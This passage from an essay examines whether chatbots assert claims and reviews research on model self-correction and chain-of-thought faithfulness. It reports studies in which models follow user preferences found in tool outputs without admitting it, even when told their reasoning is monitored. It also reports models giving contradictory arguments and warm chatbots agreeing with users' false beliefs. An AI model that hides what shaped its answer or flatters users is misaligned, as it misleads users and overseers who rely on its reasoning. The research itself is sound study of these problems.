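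### Neither speakers nor thermometers

Williams and Bayne think it is unsatisfactory simply to deny that chatbots assert. Chatbots inform people, which is why people keep using them. They also seem to do different things with words at different times. If a user asks for a short story about an incompetent doctor, the 90% sentence can appear in it without anyone calling it a hallucination, but in reply to a medical question it is an error. Much like people who have made a claim, chatbots defend what they said, explain it, and take it back when someone shows that it is unsupported.

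But the objections are also serious. Assertion seems to require understanding the words, having beliefs and intentions, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and being subject to the norms of assertion. It is doubtful that chatbots fully meet any of these conditions. Williams and Bayne try to account for both sides, and they reject two popular compromises.

One possibility is that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. The philosopher Philip Nickel describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. He is the one asking for flour, even though she does the talking. Perhaps a company likewise asserts things through its chatbot. But nobody at the company has seen the 90% sentence or has any view about this patient. The idea fits better where an organization endorses a system's output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose system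 issues traffic fines. A hospital could do the same with a chatbot on its website. But most people take their medical questions to a general-purpose chatbot that speaks for nobody in particular.

Williams and Bayne borrow a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who merely reads out another person's script isn't asserting anything, but a chatbot does more than that because it composes its own sentences. Deciding what to say on another person's behalf does involve making assertions, about what that person thinks, but a chatbot could do this only if it had the abilities that are in dispute.

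The other compromise is Fintan Mallory's fictionalism, the view that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine, and it asserts the 90% sentence only within the game. Mallory sees no deep difference here between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Williams and Bayne find that hard to accept, because a calculator can't defend its answer or change from informing to joking. Fictionalism also has trouble explaining a patient who cancels a holiday because of the 90%. Mallory, who compares make-believe to scientific modeling, can reply that people learn real things from it. Williams and Bayne answer that if every scientific model is make-believe in the same sense, it is no longer clear what separates a fictional asserter from a literal one.

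Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today says "zoo!" She probably only partly understands the word and has little idea of what it is to be a credible speaker, but she is on her way to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and compare it to a child's first hesitant steps. They consider chatbots proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of abilities. As evidence that chatbots have something like belief, they cite a 2024 experiment by Marks and Tegmark on two models from Meta's LLaMA family. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true.

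This account also explains why a thermometer doesn't make assertions, because a thermometer can't explain a reading, can communicate in only one way and has nothing like a belief. Williams and Bayne think people would be less sure about a thermometer without these limitations.

So the chatbot's 90% sentence is close to an assertion. The label matters less to the patient than which features of assertion are present. A chatbot can usually supply reasons on request and withdraw a claim. But it has no stake in being right, and such a stake might have made a speaker look up the prevalence before answering.

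### Telling someone, and being something one can tell from

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present models assert at all. He uses "assertion" in a narrow sense, for the kind of speech by which people pass on knowledge by giving their word. His argument runs as follows:

- Cooperative speakers have what he calls discursive respect. They give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation, and act accordingly.
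- Present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they can't be cooperative speakers.
- To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that happens when an assertion goes as it should, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
- Therefore, present language models can't make assertions.

His argument depends mostly on the claim about respect, which he supports indirectly. In a cooperative activity, anyone who receives respect owes it in return. Someone who asks a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then walks off as soon as the stranger begins to answer, plainly fails to respect him. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is mid-sentence owes it nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it the same in return, so the chatbot has none.

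This answers Freiman and Miller's question of why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee reads it over the loudspeaker but not when a computer produces the same words. Almotahari replies that passengers may learn the gate number either way, but they learn it differently. He uses Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, such as clocks, from which people can tell things. The computer is more like an indicator, though he thinks some animal signals may be a closer comparison. On this view, the chatbot's 90% sentence is, for the patient, an incorrect instrument reading.

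The argument depends heavily on people's judgments about closing tabs. Almotahari explains these judgments by saying that disrespect can't hurt a model. Someone who thinks that models may have interests could reject both the judgments and the explanation. He also allows that adults respect young children in conversation without expecting the same in return, because they act as caretakers. A chatbot could be said to act as its user's caretaker, so it might respect the user without the user owing it anything. Almotahari could answer that conversations with caretakers are not cooperative in his sense, so they contain no assertions in his sense. But then a toddler's "zoo!" is not an assertion, and his disagreement with Williams and Bayne is partly about how to use the word "assertion".

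He also points out that models often generate falsehoods because they are trained to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. Developers now also reward models for correct answers in general, but that is different from giving a model any regard for what this patient needs to know.

None of these philosophers thinks a chatbot takes responsibility for the sentence as the doctor does. Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap. In one example, an assistant tells a user that a movie starts at 8 pm. When the user complains that it didn't, the assistant apologizes. The apology has the right form, but the assistant doesn't seem capable of being responsible, and nobody else told the user anything about the movie. Löhr thinks people must either conclude that chatbots don't speak or broaden the notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers to broaden it.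 That would let the patient blame the chatbot, but it wouldn't by itself give the chatbot a reason to be careful.

### Text with nobody behind it

On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, a user called TsviBT drew a practical conclusion from similar ideas. TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that people shouldn't share or read a large language model's text as if a person had written it. According to the post, how people should interpret a text, and how they should deal with whoever published it, depends on the process that produced it. TsviBT thinks this holds even when two texts are identical and the reader sees only the text.

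The post offers several reasons, of uneven strength.

People write to show something of how they think, and they keep thinking after they publish. They notice contradictions, run experiments and correct what they wrote. TsviBT holds that no mind is investigating anything behind a model's text. Commenters objected that this was already false in 2025, since OpenAI's GPT-5 would write code, correct itself and look things up during a hard scientific task. TsviBT answered that the relevant kind of investigation produces new and interesting concepts. That claim is much narrower, and whether it is true depends on what the latest models can do.

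**The person sharing the text has something better to offer.** If the text contains surprising claims that this person hasn't investigated, it isn't fit to post. Someone who has investigated them could write something more interesting. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to share it. TsviBT would rather see the prompt. One commenter replied that a text may come out of a long exchange with a model, so readers couldn't recreate it from a prompt alone. Another pointed out that some people can investigate a question well but can't write readable prose.

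Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so listeners have to defer and treat it as assertion, and speakers must mean it that way. According to TsviBT, a speaker vouches for the truth of a claim and also implies that it is relevant and that it came from a process likely to produce true beliefs, one that will continue if somebody asks about the claim.

Listeners keep track of how reliable each speaker is on each subject, so they learn to trust one person about mathematics and another about photography. Someone who posts a false claim and then says it was only model output is falsifying that record.

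**Listeners need to trace claims to their source.** In TsviBT's example, David wants to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one witness. Model text makes tracing harder because it tends to repeat a vague consensus without a source. The patient might find the same prevalence figure on three websites that all copied it from a chatbot.

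The best reply in the comments compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The other post is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in interviews at nursing homes. If a model wrote both posts, the veterans' accounts become worthless, but anyone can still check the number.

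In the argument about the medical test, a reader can check the step from the detection rate but has to take the prevalence on trust. The reader also has to take on trust a model's statement that it has checked its figures, as with the veterans' stories. TsviBT's arguments therefore apply mainly to premises that the reader has to take on trust, and hardly at all to steps that the reader can follow.

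Other commenters complained that much human writing fails the same test. One compared model text to ghostwriting, which also supplies someone with words to present as their own, and suggested that ghostwriting had caused less trouble only because it was expensive. Another thought the post amounted to advice not to cite dubious sources without checking them, and considered recent models more reliable than most people. TsviBT could accept much of this. The post also criticizes people who share viral news without looking into it, and scientific reviews whose writers summarize everything without thinking about it. According to a note in the comments, the post is mainly about human conversation and uses models as the easiest contrast. Its best arguments apply to any text that nobody will answer for, including an anonymous leaflet.

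### Signing the argument

One comment under the post observes that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who shares it. But a person can make the text their own assertion. If a nurse copies the chatbot's 90% paragraph into a leaflet for patients and signs it, she is asserting what it says. Patients can ask her for reasons and blame her if the figure is wrong, even if she never read the paragraph. The argument is still as bad as before, and her signature gives readers a reason to trust it only if she tends to check what she signs.

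Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) presents the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that an expert's authorship is also evidence that a view deserves attention. An expert who approves a model's paper with little scrutiny provides much less of this evidence. A reader of the article objected to the assumption that human experts think better than models, which may not be true in every field.

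Scientists post papers on arXiv before peer review. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that by signing a paper each author "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were produced, Research Information reports. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked model output risk a year's suspension. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the output wasn't checked, such as citations of papers that don't exist, or a leftover model comment with instructions to fill in the real numbers.

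LessWrong used to have a similar principle. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* said established users "must vouch for everything in the result" and should spend at least a minute on every 50 words. In 2026 the moderators announced stricter rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, citing TsviBT's post as an influence. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must now go into a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Software rejects posts that look too much like unmarked model text.

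The moderators' reason doesn't depend on whether models have minds. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. Even if the sentence were true, it would have misled readers about what the author believes.

The two sets of rules treat the nurse's paragraph differently depending on how she produced it.

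| How the nurse produced the text | LessWrong's 2026 policy | arXiv's rule |
|---|---|---|
| She pasted the model's text without reading it | She must mark it as model output | She is responsible, and risks suspension if the text proves that she didn't check |
| She checked and edited the model's text | She must still mark it | She is responsible for any remaining errors |
| She wrote it herself, using facts that a model found | No mark needed | She is responsible for the facts, including any invented references |
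| She wrote it and a model lightly edited it | No mark needed | She is responsible for the edited text |

The AI researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a draft, has a model rewrite it, and then edits the result. He asked whether, instead of using the marked blocks, he could declare that he stood by a post as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator replied, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call". Experienced users had also misjudged whether they endorsed what a model had written for them. The moderators were still happy with Nanda's posts, and offered to let authors skip the blocks if they asked first and the text held up.

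Neither forum can easily tell whether someone checked an argument. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that arXiv's rule might be impossible to police at scale (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). An invented reference is evidence that nobody checked, but a paragraph that mistakes a detection rate for the chance of illness looks like an error any tired author could make. A person who signed such a paragraph unread would therefore probably keep the right to submit.

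## Finding out whether the model checked its own work

Peirce's test depends on what a reasoner does with a faulty inference. A finished argument doesn't show this, so researchers have to give the model a mistake to catch. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a model has "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". Suppose a model tells a patient that he has a 90% chance of being ill, then redoes the sum and takes the claim back. In their view, it has written something that looks like a correction without testing anything.

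### The argument that models can't check

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a model's output as a random walk from token to token, with the conclusion being wherever the walk ends. They say the process doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones, because both come from the same probability distribution. They also say that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty or error, so the words "I'm not sure" don't reflect any internal signal, and a model can defend a judgment only by generating more plausible text.

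They add that their claim doesn't depend on how often models are wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly wouldn't refute it. Evidence about how models reach their answers could refute it, such as a finding that a model drops wrong answers more readily than right ones, or that the working it writes changes the answer it was going to give.

Describing text generation as a random walk doesn't rule out that the model checked its work. The description leaves open how the model computes each probability, and a model could give "9%" a high probability because it has just redone the sum. Millière and Buckner's objection to treating token prediction as a full description of a model applies here too.

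### Counting the answers that change

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models write after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models. They used another model to mark every line in each chain of thought that gave a candidate answer, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

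Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures seem to show that the checks are empty, but a check that confirms a right answer hasn't failed. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still checked it. Most of the first answers in this study were right, so most reflections had nothing to correct. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five problem sets, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 got 24 of the 500 problems wrong at first. It gave 6.34 candidate answers per solution on average, and therefore 5.34 reflections. Even if it had repaired all 24 mistakes with one reflection each, the share of reflections that corrected anything would have been only

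$$\frac{24}{500 \times 5.34} \approx 0.9\%$$

A more useful figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later overturns. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for first and final answers allow an estimate:

$$\text{net share repaired} = \frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{100\% - \text{first accuracy}}$$

Averaged over the five problem sets, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, a net correction of about 19% of its wrong answers. This was the highest share among the eight models, and the lowest was about 7%. The models may have corrected larger shares than these, because any right answers they changed to wrong ones lower the net figure.

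The average hides large differences between problem sets. These are approximate counts for DeepSeek-R1, worked out from its accuracies:

| Problem set | Solutions | Wrong at first | Wrong at the end | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 24 | 8 | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 675 | 146 | 117 | 20% |
| AIME 2024 | 960 | 100 | 96 | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 960 | 136 | 132 | 3% |
| AMC | 332 | 12 | 14 | None (two more wrong) |

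The MATH-500 result may overstate how often DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself. People who reviewed a sample of the candidate answers found that about 6% were not properly extracted, so some of the 24 "wrong" first answers may have been intermediate values that the marking model wrongly treated as answers. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever recovered from a wrong first answer on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, and a reader most needs the model's checks on problems like these.

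The later text still had some value. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

### Its own mistake or the user's

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it can't recognize the mistake or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and having the model continue from there. Asked what 1 + 1 is, one model left "The answer is 3" standing in its own reply, but when the user wrote the same thing, the model explained at some length that the answer is 2.

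Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share corrected as the model's own mistake}}{\text{share corrected as the user's mistake}}$$

A model's blind spot is the fraction by which its correction rate falls when the mistakes are its own rather than the user's. If a model corrects 80% of the mistakes when they are the user's but only 28.4% when they are its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284/0.80 = 0.645, or 64.5%. That was also the average for 14 open non-reasoning models, which could recognize many of the mistakes they left uncorrected.

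As Tsui points out, the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use, because the researcher planted these mistakes. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer only 4.5% of the time after a planted mistake, but 79.3% when "Wait" followed the mistake. With the reasoning mode on, it reached the right answer 89.4% of the time. So a model that seems unable to correct itself may only need a prompt to start checking. But Peirce's test requires a reasoner to keep good inferences as well as drop bad ones, and every item in the experiment contained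 a mistake, so it couldn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Reasoning models corrected mistakes in their own replies about as often as mistakes in the user's message, and some did slightly better with their own. On school mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of the mistakes in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. This is strong evidence against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view, because the model usually reached the right answer even though its own text already contained a false step that nobody had pointed out.

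A model can have a small blind spot and still be a poor checker, because the formula compares only two rates. On a harder set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way recovered from 48.9% of its own mistakes and 49.1% of the user's. Its blind spot was close to zero, but it failed to recover from about half the mistakes of each kind.

### Asking for a review

People often ask a model to check its answer. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that the models of that time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying.

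Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, found much the same with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and reviewed its own answer and reasoning up to ten times, stopping when it found no errors. The reviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on American licensing questions from 87.8% to 88.8%. They lowered it from 91.4% to 90.6% on Spanish medical exams and from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts.

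GPT-4o approved over 85% of its first answers in every test. It had answered 354 of the 500 questions about abstracts correctly and 146 incorrectly, so even if it approved every correct answer, it must also have approved over 70 wrong ones. If a patient asks such a model "Are you sure?", a yes is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

What the model does during a review also matters. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ wrote after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

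The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the text after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened if it had done something differently, and change its strategy. The model corrected 43 of the 62 answers, so these models could often find a mistake when told how to look. But the researchers tested only wrong answers. A patient who doesn't know whether an answer is wrong needs a prompt that also doesn't cause the model to change right answers.

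Users can also push a model toward the wrong answer. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes an experiment with seven older models in long conversations. Four of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. But some of the seven went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim when faced with repeated false statements. All seven were easier to mislead about obscure topics.

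Correcting every error on request is therefore not enough to show that a model checked its work. If the model always gives way, a patient who doubts the correct figure of 9% might talk it back into 90%.

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2, a more recent reasoning model, monitored itself more effectively than DeepSeek-R1 did.

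### When the answer settles

A model can write a good check that has no effect on its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps produced the answer. Yu and colleagues tested this on puzzles by cutting chains short and making the model answer immediately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an earlier version of the test.

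In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three open reasoning models, using only problems where the written steps helped. The models' confidence in their final answers usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4's reasoning and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

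Before the boundary, in many cases, a model would have confidently given one answer if interrupted early and a different one a few sentences later. In the patient's case, a model might answer "90%" if interrupted after the first sentence and "9%" once it had written out how many healthy people test positive. The model would then have withdrawn an answer because of working it had written, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues say cannot happen.

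After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked their answers, but the answers hardly changed. The researchers call this text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it.

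"Epiphenomenal" is probably too strong a word, though. When the researchers changed half the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was using that text to some extent. Also, a check that finds no mistake should leave the answer unchanged. Showing that a recheck does nothing would require putting a mistake before the boundary and seeing whether the model catches it afterward. Tsui ran a test close to this one by planting mistakes, and reasoning models often caught them.

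How much the written steps matter also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program called a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared its predictions with those of another model that saw only the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start, well before the model reading the text could. On harder graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and from its text at about the same pace. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B.

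The researchers also found that a model backtracked or had a sudden realization almost only in answers where the probe detected a large change in the model's confidence. So "Wait, that's wrong" is often a sign of real uncertainty. But the change in confidence didn't always happen at the same step as the words, so a reader can't assume that a particular "wait" marks the moment the model changed its answer.

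Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence was a good guide to how often it would be right. This is evidence against the claim that models have no internal signal of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a model uses the signal when it writes "I'm not sure".

### Reasons the model leaves out

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. Researchers at Anthropic used this test in 2025 and found that reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used.

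Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, used a stricter standard. A model can mention a user's opinion without admitting that it is tailoring the answer to suit it, so they counted a chain of thought as admitting this only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer. They tested 15 open models, including some of the largest from 2026. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leanings appear either in the message or in material that a tool returns, such as emails or browsing history. Some versions state the preference outright, while others leave the model to infer it.

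All 15 models were less open about following a preference when it came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less open when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

The researchers also calculated how often a model followed a preference without saying so:

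$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{share of answers that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that admit it})$$

If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and discloses this in 40% of those, it follows the preference without disclosing it in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers. Suppose an assistant with access to the patient's email finds messages in which he says he is certain he is ill. It might choose a high estimate of the disease's prevalence and write a careful calculation from it without mentioning the emails.

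A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when no hint has been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair was whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers should be no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, often because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200, in one case arguing that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

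The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much less accurate on one than the other and the error matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. Reversing a question may lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain some of the contradictions. But the researchers also found that the lean toward yes or no was partly present in a model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning.

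They found a different problem in hard mathematics. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through a clearly illogical step and presented the answer as proved. When the researchers showed the same model the step in a separate conversation, it classified the step as illogical. Like the models in Tsui's experiment, it could recognize the fault but hadn't done so in its own work.

### Unfaithful but sound

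An unfaithful argument can still be good. This medical puzzle may appear so often in a model's training data that the model settles on 9% immediately and then writes out the calculation. The calculation didn't produce the answer, but it is correct, and a patient who follows it has a good reason to believe the conclusion. An argument can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model answers "90%" because it treats the detection rate as the chance of illness, and its written argument does the same.

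Faithfulness matters more when the reader has to take a premise on trust. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often altered facts to fit their answers, for example by giving the same film different release dates in reply to opposite questions. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion follows would find nothing wrong with either argument. Similarly, the patient can check the model's arithmetic but can't tell whether his emails influenced the prevalence it chose.

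Knowing where the 9% came from also helps predict what the model will do next. If the calculation produced it, the model should give a different answer when the prevalence changes. If the model reproduced the figure from similar puzzles, it may give 9% again even for a clinic where half the patients are ill.

### Training models to find their own mistakes

Training affects how well models check themselves, but more examples of checking don't always help. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions with either few or many reflections. More reflections raised final accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but nearly all of this came from better first answers. They also varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection corrected a mistake, from none to all, and this made no difference to how well the models corrected their own mistakes. After a wrong candidate answer,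 the chance that the next one was right stayed between about 4% and 6%.

Tsui, by contrast, trained a small Llama model on only 5,306 reasoning examples and reduced its blind spot by 76%. The two results are compatible because the Llama model had seen few examples of self-correction in its earlier training, so it may have learned to start checking. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, every group learned from solutions full of rechecking, and the groups differed only in whether the rechecks had found anything. Starting to check may be much easier to learn than finding a difficult mistake.

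In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyze mathematically which checks are useful. They treat a solution as a path through a tree of possible steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A single attempt then has only about a 1% chance of succeeding (0.8²⁰). If a review finds the first wrong step, the model can avoid every path through that step. Under the assumptions of their proof, the number of attempts needed then grows much more slowly as problems get longer.

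Reviews that find only later mistakes help far less. Wolf and colleagues show that if reviews check only the second half of the solution until they have ruled out every wrong step there, the chance of choosing a correct first step may not improve for exponentially many attempts. For a 20-step solution, that means 2¹⁰, or 1,024, attempts. In their model, confirming a wrong step does harm because it makes that step more likely next time. In the patient's case, a review that improved only the advice about treatment would not correct the confusion about the detection rate.

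Developers can also reward a model for finding its own mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. A second model, which DeepSeek trained to find faults in proofs, grades both. The first model gets a higher reward for identifying a real fault in its proof than for labelling a faulty proof correct, which encourages it to fix the faults it finds before finishing. DeepSeek also trained the grading model to report only real faults, since otherwise it could score well by inventing them.

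This differs from rewarding only the final answer, because a lucky answer at the end of a bad proof no longer earns full marks. It is also closer to what Peirce had in mind, since the training improves the model's habit of criticizing its own work. But the proof-writing model still learns its standards from another model, and can learn to miss the same faults.

### Signs a reader can see

A reader often has little evidence of whether a model checked its work. Many commercial products hide the full chain of thought or show a summary, so the reader may see only "I have double-checked this figure". Chen and colleagues chose open models for their study partly because they could read the original chain of thought.

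When the full chain is visible, the amount of rechecking can mislead. In the study by Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.3 candidate answers per solution on the easy MATH-500 problems, but only 3.0 on the much harder AIME 2025 problems. A solution with many rechecks may therefore be right simply because the problem was easy.

The content of a check is more informative. In an example from Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 found that a problem gave part of a triangle an area of 288, although its coordinates gave the whole triangle an area of only 81. It concluded that the coordinates were just for drawing the figure and started again. A reader can confirm that contradiction without knowing anything about the model. In another solution, DeepSeek-R1 settled on a wrong answer because of "the time I've spent and the references I recall". Guesses and half-remembered comparisons tended to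 come later in its wrong solutions than in its right ones, so a long calculation that ends with one is a reason for suspicion.

The patient can use a visible correction in the same way. If the model withdraws the 90% figure after working out how many sick and healthy people test positive, he can check that arithmetic without knowing whether it caused the model to change its answer.

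## Allowing for the effect of fluent writing on the reader

The patient can check the arithmetic in a model's correction, but he may not bother if the answer already seems right. How right it seems depends partly on how well the text reads. Researchers have measured such effects in several recent experiments, but most used short factual answers. Only a few used arguments, which contain more that a reader can check and more that might impress him.

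### Why easy reading feels like truth

People believe a statement more readily when it is easy to take in, a tendency psychologists call the truth effect. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Although the color was no evidence of whether a statement was true, people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones.

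This habit usually does little harm. Familiar statements are easier to take in, and people probably hear a true statement about everyday matters more often than any particular false one. In longer texts, clarity tends to go with understanding. A student who hasn't understood a proof, for example, usually writes a muddled version of it. Writing well also takes time, which gives the writer a chance to notice mistakes.

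Fluency helps readers judge whether a text is true only if writers are less fluent when they are wrong, and a language model is just as fluent either way. In *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) names the truth effect as one reason readers may feel that a model is deceiving them. Developers train models to write plausible text and readers take plausibility for truth, so readers can be deceived even if nobody intended it.

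Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this condition epistemia: plausible wording replaces evaluation, and readers feel that they know something without having judged it. They could be right about readers even if they are wrong that models can't check their own work.

### Fluent, chatty and warm chatbots

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The fluent wording may have made up for errors that people noticed, or they may have noticed neither the errors nor the wording. Either way, a patient who relied on his impression of the two systems would have no reason to prefer the accurate one.

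*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave false information in a more or less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Sundar points out that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person who asked. The style also weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition.

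Warmth can have a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm. Warmth can also make the answers less accurate. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), chatbots that researchers had trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect beliefs, and their accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions.

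The way a text is written doesn't always affect readers this much. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested 606 people and found that neither human-like language nor stated uncertainty significantly changed their trust. A patient may therefore not become more careful just because an answer includes a warning that it could be wrong. A single result can't rule out a small effect, though, and people may respond differently to different topics and chatbots.

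The Radboud study and the experiment by Liao and Sundar tested answers that give information, so they don't show how fluency affects someone trying to follow an argument from its premises to its conclusion.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

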